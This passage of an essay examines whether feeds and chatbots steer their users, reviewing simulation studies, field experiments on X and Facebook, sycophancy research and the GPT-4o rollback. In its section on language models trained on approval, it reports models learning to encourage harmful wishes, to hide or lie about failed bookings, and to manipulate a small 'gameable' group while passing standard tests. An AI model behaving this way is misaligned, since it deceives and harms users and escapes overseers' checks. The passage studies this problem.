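A program can also change its user without pursuing any incentive to do so. Suppose the app has a one-day horizon but occasionally tries an item at random, as many learning programs do. After it happens to show B twice, the user clicks B with probability 0.6. B is now the better choice even for a single day, so the app shows it from then on.

Showing B every day on a fixed plan changes the user, but it is not yet control by feedback, because the app does not correct her if she departs from the plan. An app that makes a new plan each morning does correct her: if a holiday takes her interest back to 0.4 with six days left, the best plan is to show B again until her interest recovers.

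### Training methods that reveal the incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a small change in training could reveal a hidden incentive. Their systems were very simple, even by the standards of 2020. In one test, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lost the program half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. A program that always cooperated averaged 0 points a round, and one that always defected averaged −0.5. The researchers scored the program only on the present round, so it was supposed to defect.

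With ordinary training, the programs almost always did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Nobody had changed the score, but a copy that had been cooperating was benefiting from its earlier moves when the copies were compared, so it was more likely to be kept.

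Some programs failed even without this outer layer of selection. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although it counted only the current round's points. A program that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0 points, or defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, so it estimates a higher score for cooperating.

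The researchers also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender's score measured how accurately it predicted clicks, so it could raise its score by changing its readers' interests or by driving away the readers who were hard to predict. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up the whole audience.

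The experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows that the training method can increase drift even when the objective stays the same. It does not show that real readers drift, because the drift was built into the simulation. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, but less in weaker ones. A test on a weak early version could therefore miss the problem.

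### Simulated changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much a longer horizon matters. They simulated users who all started with similar tastes and gradually adjusted them to what they expected to be shown, following a model from economics. Some tastes made the users' choices more predictable, which made those tastes more useful to the recommender.

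One recommender maximised immediate engagement. A second maximised engagement over the whole sequence, using *reinforcement learning*, a method that tries actions and makes the rewarding ones more likely. A third did the same, but its score also counted how well the content suited two other sets of tastes: the users' initial tastes, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives the total value of the chosen content, judged by each set of tastes.

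| Content judged by | Immediate | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the immediate one by moving nearly all users to the same narrow range of tastes. By the users' original standards, what they ended up choosing was worth nothing, even though the recommender ranked best of the three on engagement.

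Even with its short horizon, the immediate recommender moved users in the same direction, though less strongly. As with the news site, the researchers chose conditions in which the system would gain by changing its users, and they warn that not every real setting is like this.

### Language models trained on approval

Chatbots made the question more pressing because they can choose their words for each user, whereas a recommender can only choose among existing items. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the answers, and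 training then made highly rated answers more likely. The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
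| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

These four results differ in how well they show that a system gains by changing people. In the political setting, the model gains from opinions the user already holds, and the same is largely true in the therapy setting. In the booking setting, the user gives a good rating because the model has made her believe something false. The advice setting comes closest to the two-item app, since the model made users more likely to take a harmful action and later received better ratings from those who took it. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience whenever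 they took that action.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users *gameable*, meaning that they would reward harmful answers. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen with such a small group. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of all users, while encouragement gets one from 90 per cent of gameable users and 10 per cent of the others (these are not the study's figures).

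| Policy, with 2% of users gameable | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 60.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 60.6% |

A model that treats everyone alike should give sound advice, but one that can tell users apart gains by treating the 2 per cent differently, because it loses nothing with the rest. The gain is smaller when the group is smaller, but it never becomes a loss.

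Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. After the training with 2 per cent gameable users, the model's scores for flattery and toxic language did not change, because those tests contained nothing like the users it had learned to single out. Reading the model's written reasoning did not help much either, because the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

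Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in this study, arguing that testing their method on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. They point to a separate study in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions. Their own results show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do.

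### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' ratings. The update, released over 24 and 25 April, was *sycophantic*, which means that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

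OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

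A modest change in the weights can be enough to tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and the users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.3 points ahead. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the candid answer wins by 0.05. If they count 80 per cent as much, the flattering answer wins by 0.04. (OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

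OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

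The episode fits the simulations well, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes or measure whether the update changed any users. A model can gain approval by flattering people who already like flattery, without making them like it more. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

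OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. A general test would probably have caught this update, since users noticed the problem within days. But the experiment with 2 per cent gameable users suggests that such a test could miss a model that flatters only a few users.

### Shorter horizons

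The simplest remedy is to give the system a short horizon, as in the app that counts one or two days and picks A. Designers can do this without knowing users' tastes. But Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among many copies can undo it. An engineer who keeps whichever version earned more clicks over a month may undo it too. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by regularly moving each program to a different copy of its environment, so that any later benefit from its actions would go to another program. This largely worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

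A short horizon also gives less protection when the system is a chatbot. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes even though each therapy conversation was a single exchange. The user reads the answer before rating it, so one message can change her state of mind and earn the reward. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but they suspect that their training method was too unstable to take advantage of the longer horizons.

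Sometimes a short horizon is itself the problem. In an example from Dean and colleagues, a viewer's attention falls by half with each video and then rises by the video's quality, and her watch time is quality times attention. If quality is always 1, her attention and watch time both settle at 2, but if quality is always 0.5, her attention settles at 1 and her watch time at 0.5.

Now suppose that the poor videos carry more advertising and earn 2.5 times as much per minute. A poor video shown to an attentive viewer earns 2.5 and a good one earns 2, so a short-sighted program switches to poor videos. Her attention falls until each poor video earns 1.25. By then a good video would earn only 1, so the program never switches back. A program with a longer horizon would have kept showing good videos, which is better for both the viewer and the company.

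In its first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Longer-term measures might well discourage flattery that people tire of, but they would also reward a model for making people depend on it. No time horizon is safe in every case, because the right one depends on how people change.

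### Objectives that exclude the path through the user

Designers can also keep a long horizon but exclude changes in the user's opinions from the score. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, instead of her actual clicks. In the two-item app, B then scores 0.4 every day. Ten days of B score 4.0 and ten days of A score 5.0, so the app picks A at any horizon. The app can still learn what she liked when she arrived, but it no longer gains by changing what she likes.

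Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be one example. The designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would develop if the system took it. They then score every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way. This removes the control incentive without anyone having to specify which beliefs people ought to hold.

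The method has three weaknesses.

1. **It needs a good model of users.** For effects more than one step ahead, Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments alone cannot separate the path through the user from the others. The click predictor must also exclude the effects of past influence. If engineers train it on people who have already seen B five times, it will predict 0.9 for B, and the app will show B after all. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on people who have each seen only one post.
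2. **Other variables can act as proxies.** Suppose the designers exclude the user's opinions but still reward new subscriptions. If angry people subscribe to more channels, the program gains by making people angry, just as it did before.
3. **Side effects remain.** Suppose a third item, C, gets a click 60 per cent of the time from the start and leaves the user slightly angrier after each showing. The app gains nothing from her anger, but it shows C every day for the clicks, and she becomes angry anyway.

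Farquhar and colleagues accept the last point and restrict their claim to *stable* parts of the world, where accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people hear many different views and can think for themselves. That is less reassuring for someone who gets most of her news from one feed. Proving that a system is stable also remains an unsolved problem.

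### Penalties and filters

A *penalty* on change would also discourage side effects such as the user's anger. The extra terms in Carroll and colleagues' third recommender work this way. They lower the value of content that suits only the tastes the recommender has created. Its users stayed much closer to their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but in their figures engagement is 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, which would matter to a company paid by engagement.

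The penalty also has to be weighted heavily enough. If the two-item app adds its clicks to the value of the items under the user's original tastes, always showing A scores 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0 and always showing B scores 7.5 + 4.0 = 11.5, so the app still favors B. A scores higher only if the original tastes count more than 2.5 times as much as the actual clicks.

Designers cannot observe users' tastes directly, so they would have to estimate how far those tastes have moved. Carroll and colleagues tested this by training a model on simulated users' past choices. The model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. But the estimated score was still well below the penalised recommender's, and a penalty based on such estimates worked nearly as well as one based on the true tastes. Real people are more complicated than the simulated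 users, so estimates of their tastes would probably be worse.

Williams and colleagues tried to remove bad behaviour from the training data. They mixed in conversations from standard safety datasets, up to three quarters of the total, which did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second language model discard harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the ratings still rewarded any way of hiding a failed booking that got past the filter. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

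### Influence that people want

These remedies also restrict influence that people would welcome. Suppose B in the two-item app is a set of exercises on fractions, A is a set on addition, and a click is a correct answer. A pupil gets 40 per cent of the fraction exercises right at first and 90 per cent after five sessions. The numbers and the diagram are the same as before, but changing the user is now the purpose of the app. An objective based on the pupil's original ability would set her addition every day and never teach her fractions.

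A penalty on change raises the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues do not want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed, so they also compare users' tastes with what those tastes would have become under random recommendations. They call the change under random recommendations "natural", but it only roughly approximates what people would choose if they could see everything on offer. A pupil would learn something from random exercises but could learn more from a good teacher, and the teacher would be penalized for the difference.

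Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive to change people is different from adding an incentive to keep them the same. Without either incentive, a program can still show someone a good argument that changes her mind, as long as the argument also suits the interests she came with. This is an advantage of removing the incentive over penalising change, but it allows teaching only as a side effect.

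Designers therefore have to decide which changes in its users a system may pursue. This is easy for arithmetic, because the pupil, her parents and the school all want her to improve, and a test can check whether she has. For political opinions, Farquhar and colleagues point out, there may be no agreed ranking of outcomes, and it may be wrong to build one into a machine. A general-purpose chatbot both teaches arithmetic and discusses politics, sometimes in the same conversation, so its designers cannot simply allow or forbid it to pursue its objective by changing the user.

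## What experiments show about feeds and chatbots

Apart from the GPT-4o episode, the evidence on learning systems so far has come mainly from simulated users. Simulations can show what a system would gain by changing people, but not how much real systems change them. Several teams have studied real users of feeds and chatbots. Two of the feed studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people or posts differ. An effect of 0.1 SD is small, and would move an average person past about 4 per cent of the others.

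### What an engagement ranking selects

An engagement ranking predicts which posts each user is most likely to click on, share or linger over, and puts those at the top. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the ranking used by Twitter, now called X. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

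The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but the ranked political tweets lower than the recent ones (0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking on, so the political tweets that held their attention were not the ones they said they wanted.

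Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from the tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a real feed built this way might do better.

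People also notice some of a feed's pull on them. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021), 120 American users listed what made them feel most and least in control of their time in the YouTube app. Recommendations and autoplay mostly made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. In design sessions with 13 users, people wanted more control when they had come for something specific, such as a recipe, but were happy to let the app choose when they wanted to relax. These users reported how in control they felt, which may differ from how much a feed changes them.

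### Moving hostile posts up or down

The audit recorded feelings immediately after each tweet, so it can't show whether they lasted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues followed 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer before the 2024 US election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded. It changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile political posts down for some participants and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

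A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence, and classed posts with at least four as hostile. One treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, and the other raised it by 23 per cent.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with three years or more of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That sounds dramatic, but a shift of two degrees is small, and the intervals only just exclude zero. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were reading,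 but not measurably in the survey afterwards. (These figures are from the preprint; *Science* published the study in 2025.)

About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. A feed can therefore change how people feel without their sensing any loss of control.

The treatments did not significantly change how often people opened X, how long they stayed or how much they shared. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. So the experiment shows that a feed can change people's feelings, but gives little evidence that X would gain from changing them this way.

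### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In that experiment, the researchers chose which posts to move. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 who finished had already been using the ranked feed.

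Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share following any conservative account was also higher, at 12 per cent compared with 8. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

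Turning off the ranked feed had no detectable effect on the opinions of people who had been using it. This group was three times as large, so a reversal of 0.12 SD would have been easy to detect.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. X's ranked feed showed more posts from conservatives and political activists, and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations, than the chronological feed. Some users then followed the activists, and those follows remain when the ranking is turned off. Among participants moved to the ranked feed, even their chronological feeds came to contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts.

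However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways nobody measured. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

### Why the Facebook experiments found so little

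During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The change lowered engagement and substantially altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes (Guess et al., 2023). Another of the election experiments, which changed how much people saw from sources on their own political side, found no effect on attitudes either.

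| Experiment | Length | Hostility to the other party | Opinions on issues | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, ranking off | Up to 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change | Fell |
| X, ranking off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change | No significant change |
| X, ranking on | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative | Rose by 0.14 SD |
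| X, hostile posts moved | 7 days | About 2 degrees either way | Not reported | No significant change |

*Duration* doesn't explain the pattern, since the shortest experiment changed hostility and the longest did not.

Differences in what the researchers changed explain more of the results. Both experiments that turned a ranking off found no change in attitudes, as one would expect if the ranking's effects persist through the accounts people follow. Moving only hostile posts is also a more precise intervention than replacing the whole feed, which changes many things at once.

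The outcome measured also matters. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the authors works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

The platform may matter as well. In 2023, X's ranking favoured conservative posts for users of both parties. A ranking that amplified both sides might move people in opposite directions, and those shifts would cancel out in their average opinions.

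Turning a ranking on for Facebook users who have never had one would separate these explanations, but nobody has run that experiment. All four comparisons also miss a slower effect. Milli and colleagues point out that people write what the ranking rewards, and switching one reader's feed doesn't change what everyone else writes.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can respond directly to one person's situation, and the measured effects are larger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often 11 language models side with the user. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

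The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a flattering version, which approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half used one that did not flatter. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group felt 1.03 points more in the right than the other group and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

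In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined dispute. The effects were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 for willingness to make amends. A warmer tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people also rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute, which may partly explain their effects.

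Because people were assigned at random, this experiment is the strongest evidence that chatbots can change people's judgement. But it covers one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, and it measures what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. It also compares two chatbots with each other, so some of the difference may come from the unflattering one making people doubt themselves.

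### Real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude's developer, Anthropic, employs two of the four authors and supplied the data. Outsiders cannot check the conversations, though the researchers have published their classification prompts.

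They looked for three ways in which a conversation might lead someone away from reality or from her own values:

- **Distorted beliefs.** In a severe case, Claude confirms a user's delusion, for instance that the government is plotting against her.
- **Borrowed values.** The user relies on Claude to tell her what is right and wrong.
- **Delegated actions.** The user has Claude make many of her decisions or write her personal messages, and carries them out as written.

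A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a loose standard, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

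Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle involved a moderate or severe case of any kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. In another 0.018 per cent, users had typically sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

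Sharma and colleagues regard the figures for actual harm as a lower bound, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot. But classifier errors could also make the figures too high. As with the hospital monitor, false alarms matter most when the real event is rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce the 0.076 per cent figure.

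The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted on advice and regretted it were rated much lower, so users seem to penalise harm mainly when they notice it.

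Such ratings might reward a model for harmful answers, depending on how the developer uses them. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. For each of 360 invented conversations, they generated 32 answers and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely as the average answer to encourage dependence or false beliefs. Unlike the users' ratings, the preference model's scores did not favour harmful answers, but they did not reliably count against them either.

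The study has no comparison group, so it can't rule out that someone who already believed her colleagues were spying on her would have become more convinced even without Claude. Most of the users also asked for the kind of answer they got, with questions like "am I wrong" or "what should I do," and they rarely objected to it.

### Control or only influence

A device controls a person by feedback if it senses her behaviour, changes it, benefits from the change and corrects her when she departs from the new behaviour. The studies provide good evidence on the first two conditions, weak evidence on the third and none on the fourth.

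| Study | Senses the person | What changed | Gain for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Yes | Feelings just after reading | Not measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues | The ranking does, the added rearrangement does not | Feelings towards the other party | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes | Opinions, accounts followed | More engagement |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, through messages | Judgement, intentions | Better ratings, more wish to return |
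| Sharma and colleagues | Yes, through messages | Beliefs and actions, in rare cases | Better ratings, unless users had regrets |

The gains in the last column do not show whether the third condition is met, because a system can also gain by suiting people as they already are. Gauthier and colleagues provide the most suggestive evidence that a system gains from the change itself, because someone who follows new accounts may well read more posts from them. But they did not measure how much of the extra engagement came from these new follows.

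The lasting effect of X's ranking is a reason to doubt that it was correcting people's opinions. If someone turns off a thermostat in winter, the room cools, because the thermostat was constantly working against the cold. The opinions of people who turned off X's ranking did not drift back in seven weeks. If the ranking had changed their opinions, it was not holding them in place against any strong pull, so it looks more like a push whose effect remains.

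Flattery may even be the opposite of correction. A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user thinks changes its position when she changes her mind, whereas a controller would bring her back to her earlier view. These studies therefore show that feeds and chatbots influence people, sometimes without their noticing, but they weren't designed to test for control and don't establish it.

### An experiment that could detect correction

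An observer can tell a thermostat from a fixed heater only when the weather changes. With a feed, researchers could make the equivalent change themselves.

1. They pay half of a large group of users to spend half as much time on the feed for two weeks. The other half carry on as usual.
2. When the payments stop, they randomly give half of each group the live feed, which learns from what people have just done. The rest get a frozen feed, which still chooses new posts but uses only what it had learned about each user before the experiment.
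3. They measure how quickly people return to their old habits, and how the live feed changes what it shows them.

If the paid users come back sooner with the live feed than with the frozen one, the live feed is correcting them. If they come back later with the live feed, it has adapted to their new habits. If the two feeds make no difference, any return is probably habit. A live feed may be more engaging for everyone, so the researchers would use the unpaid users to measure that advantage and subtract it.

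This would take about 19,000 people. Gauthier and colleagues had about 1,200 in the group where turning the ranking on mattered, just enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.12 SD. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people, and comparing the differences between two pairs of groups takes four times as many again. The platform would probably have to cooperate, since only it can freeze what its ranking has learned. Without its help, researchers could use a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used to keep the mix of topics constant, as a rough substitute.

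A chatbot would be easier to test. Researchers could repeat the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, but have some participants announce halfway through that they had decided to apologise. A chatbot that only flatters would probably congratulate them. If the chatbot instead reminded them of their grievances, and did so more insistently as they became firmer, that would be evidence of correction. A few weeks later, researchers could ask the participants whether they had apologised.

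## Whether control requires intent

If a chatbot did push people back towards their grievances in such an experiment, its developers would probably not have planned it. Whether the chatbot would still be controlling those people depends on what control requires. An invented case can test the competing answers.

A video service tests a change to its app every two weeks. Some viewers get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company adopts the version in which viewers start more videos per visit. After twenty changes, viewers start 22 per cent more videos. Their sessions have grown in proportion, from 30 minutes to almost 37, but nobody at the company tried to lengthen them or has checked how long they are.

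### A want or a set point

In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control this way: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants B to be in. By this definition, rain can ruin a picnic but doesn't control the picnickers, because rain doesn't want anything.

A thermostat has no wishes in the ordinary sense either, but Dennett leaves room for states that are only something like desires, and a set point seems to be one. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) treats a thermostat as a controller on purely mechanical grounds, because it has a goal and checks whether it has reached that goal. Nobody has to choose the goal, which in simple organisms comes from the genes. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) reduces the requirement to a target and a direction, meaning whether the system is set to reach the target or avoid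 it. The target can come from an engineer or from evolution.

A set point is also easier to find than a wish. If someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 22, the room warms to 22, but if she warms the room to 22 with a fan heater, the dial stays at 20. This difference helps with a puzzle that the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville raised in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (1982). He pointed out that the room's temperature switches the thermostat on and off, so the heating partly controls the thermostat, and which one we call the controller depends on our point of view. Each influences the other, but only the thermostat has a target towards which it moves the other.

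The video company has no dial, but its rule for choosing between versions acts as a set point. If the company began to keep the version that led viewers to start fewer videos, the same procedure would gradually bring the number down. By Dennett's standard this control is weak, because the company needs most of a year to change viewers' behaviour by 22 per cent and could not quickly put them in any state it liked.

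*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A thermostat has a set point but cannot set its own goal, so on this view the householder is in control and the thermostat is the system she uses. The app would not control anyone either. But Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without anything else gaining it. A viewer who means to watch for half an hour and regularly watches for 37 minutes has lost a little control over her evening, whether or not the app controls her. They treat control as a matter of degree, and she may still be fully in control of larger things, such as her job.

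### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, defined a system's purpose without reference to intentions: "The purpose of a system is what it does." He reasoned that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do (quoted in Harish, 2022, *A Constructivist’s View of POSIWID*). In an address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), Beer called the dictum "bald fact" and said it was a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions. Cristianini and Scantamburlo likewise attribute goals to whole systems, such as markets and online shops, whose participants may not know what those goals are.

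Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected in April 2025 that the dictum that a system's purpose is what it does would make every failure and side effect a purpose. By that reasoning, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients would be to cure two thirds of them, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. When he searched for the phrase on X, he mostly found people praising it as an insight. Those who gave an example nearly always took a result they disliked and accused the system's designers of wanting it.

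In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander added that knowing a system's purpose can help us predict what it will do, even when it keeps failing. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. If we assume that it is trying to keep them out, we will still correctly expect it to question security staff and intercept messages.

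The best reply, Aashish Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, distinguishes the goals of people from the purposes of systems. A bird's wings are for flying, though nobody had that goal. An institution's founders, managers and staff often have conflicting goals, so we cannot simply treat one of those goals as the institution's purpose. Reddy thinks the dictum that a system's purpose is what it does works when the system could get a different result by changing its structure. For example, a civil service that rewards caution will be slow whatever its leaders announce. He thinks the dictum works badly when the task is hard, such as curing cancer.

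This deals with the hospital example but not the buses. New York could run cleaner buses, so their emissions are avoidable, yet emitting carbon dioxide is still not their purpose. Disturbing a system is a better way to distinguish its purpose from its side effects. If the city bought electric buses, emissions would fall and nobody would try to raise them again. If roadworks closed a street, dispatchers would reroute the buses so that passengers still arrived. The bus system corrects disturbances to transport but not to its emissions. Alexander accepts that "purpose" makes sense for a system nobody designed, and one of the comments he quotes describes such a system as adapting when people push against it.

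The same test works on the video app.

| Disturbance | Videos started | Session length | What the company's tests do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company shortens every video by a third | No change | Falls from 37 minutes to 24 | Nothing brings it back |
| Many viewers set a timer that stops them after half an hour | Falls | Falls | Favour versions that get viewers past the timer |

The company's procedure controls how many videos people start. It changes session length as a side effect, much as a thermostat changes the gas bill. But when shorter sessions lead people to start fewer videos, the procedure pushes session length back up. It then meets all four conditions for controlling people by feedback, though only for the audience as a whole, because one viewer who limits sessions with a timer changes the average too little to affect which version wins.

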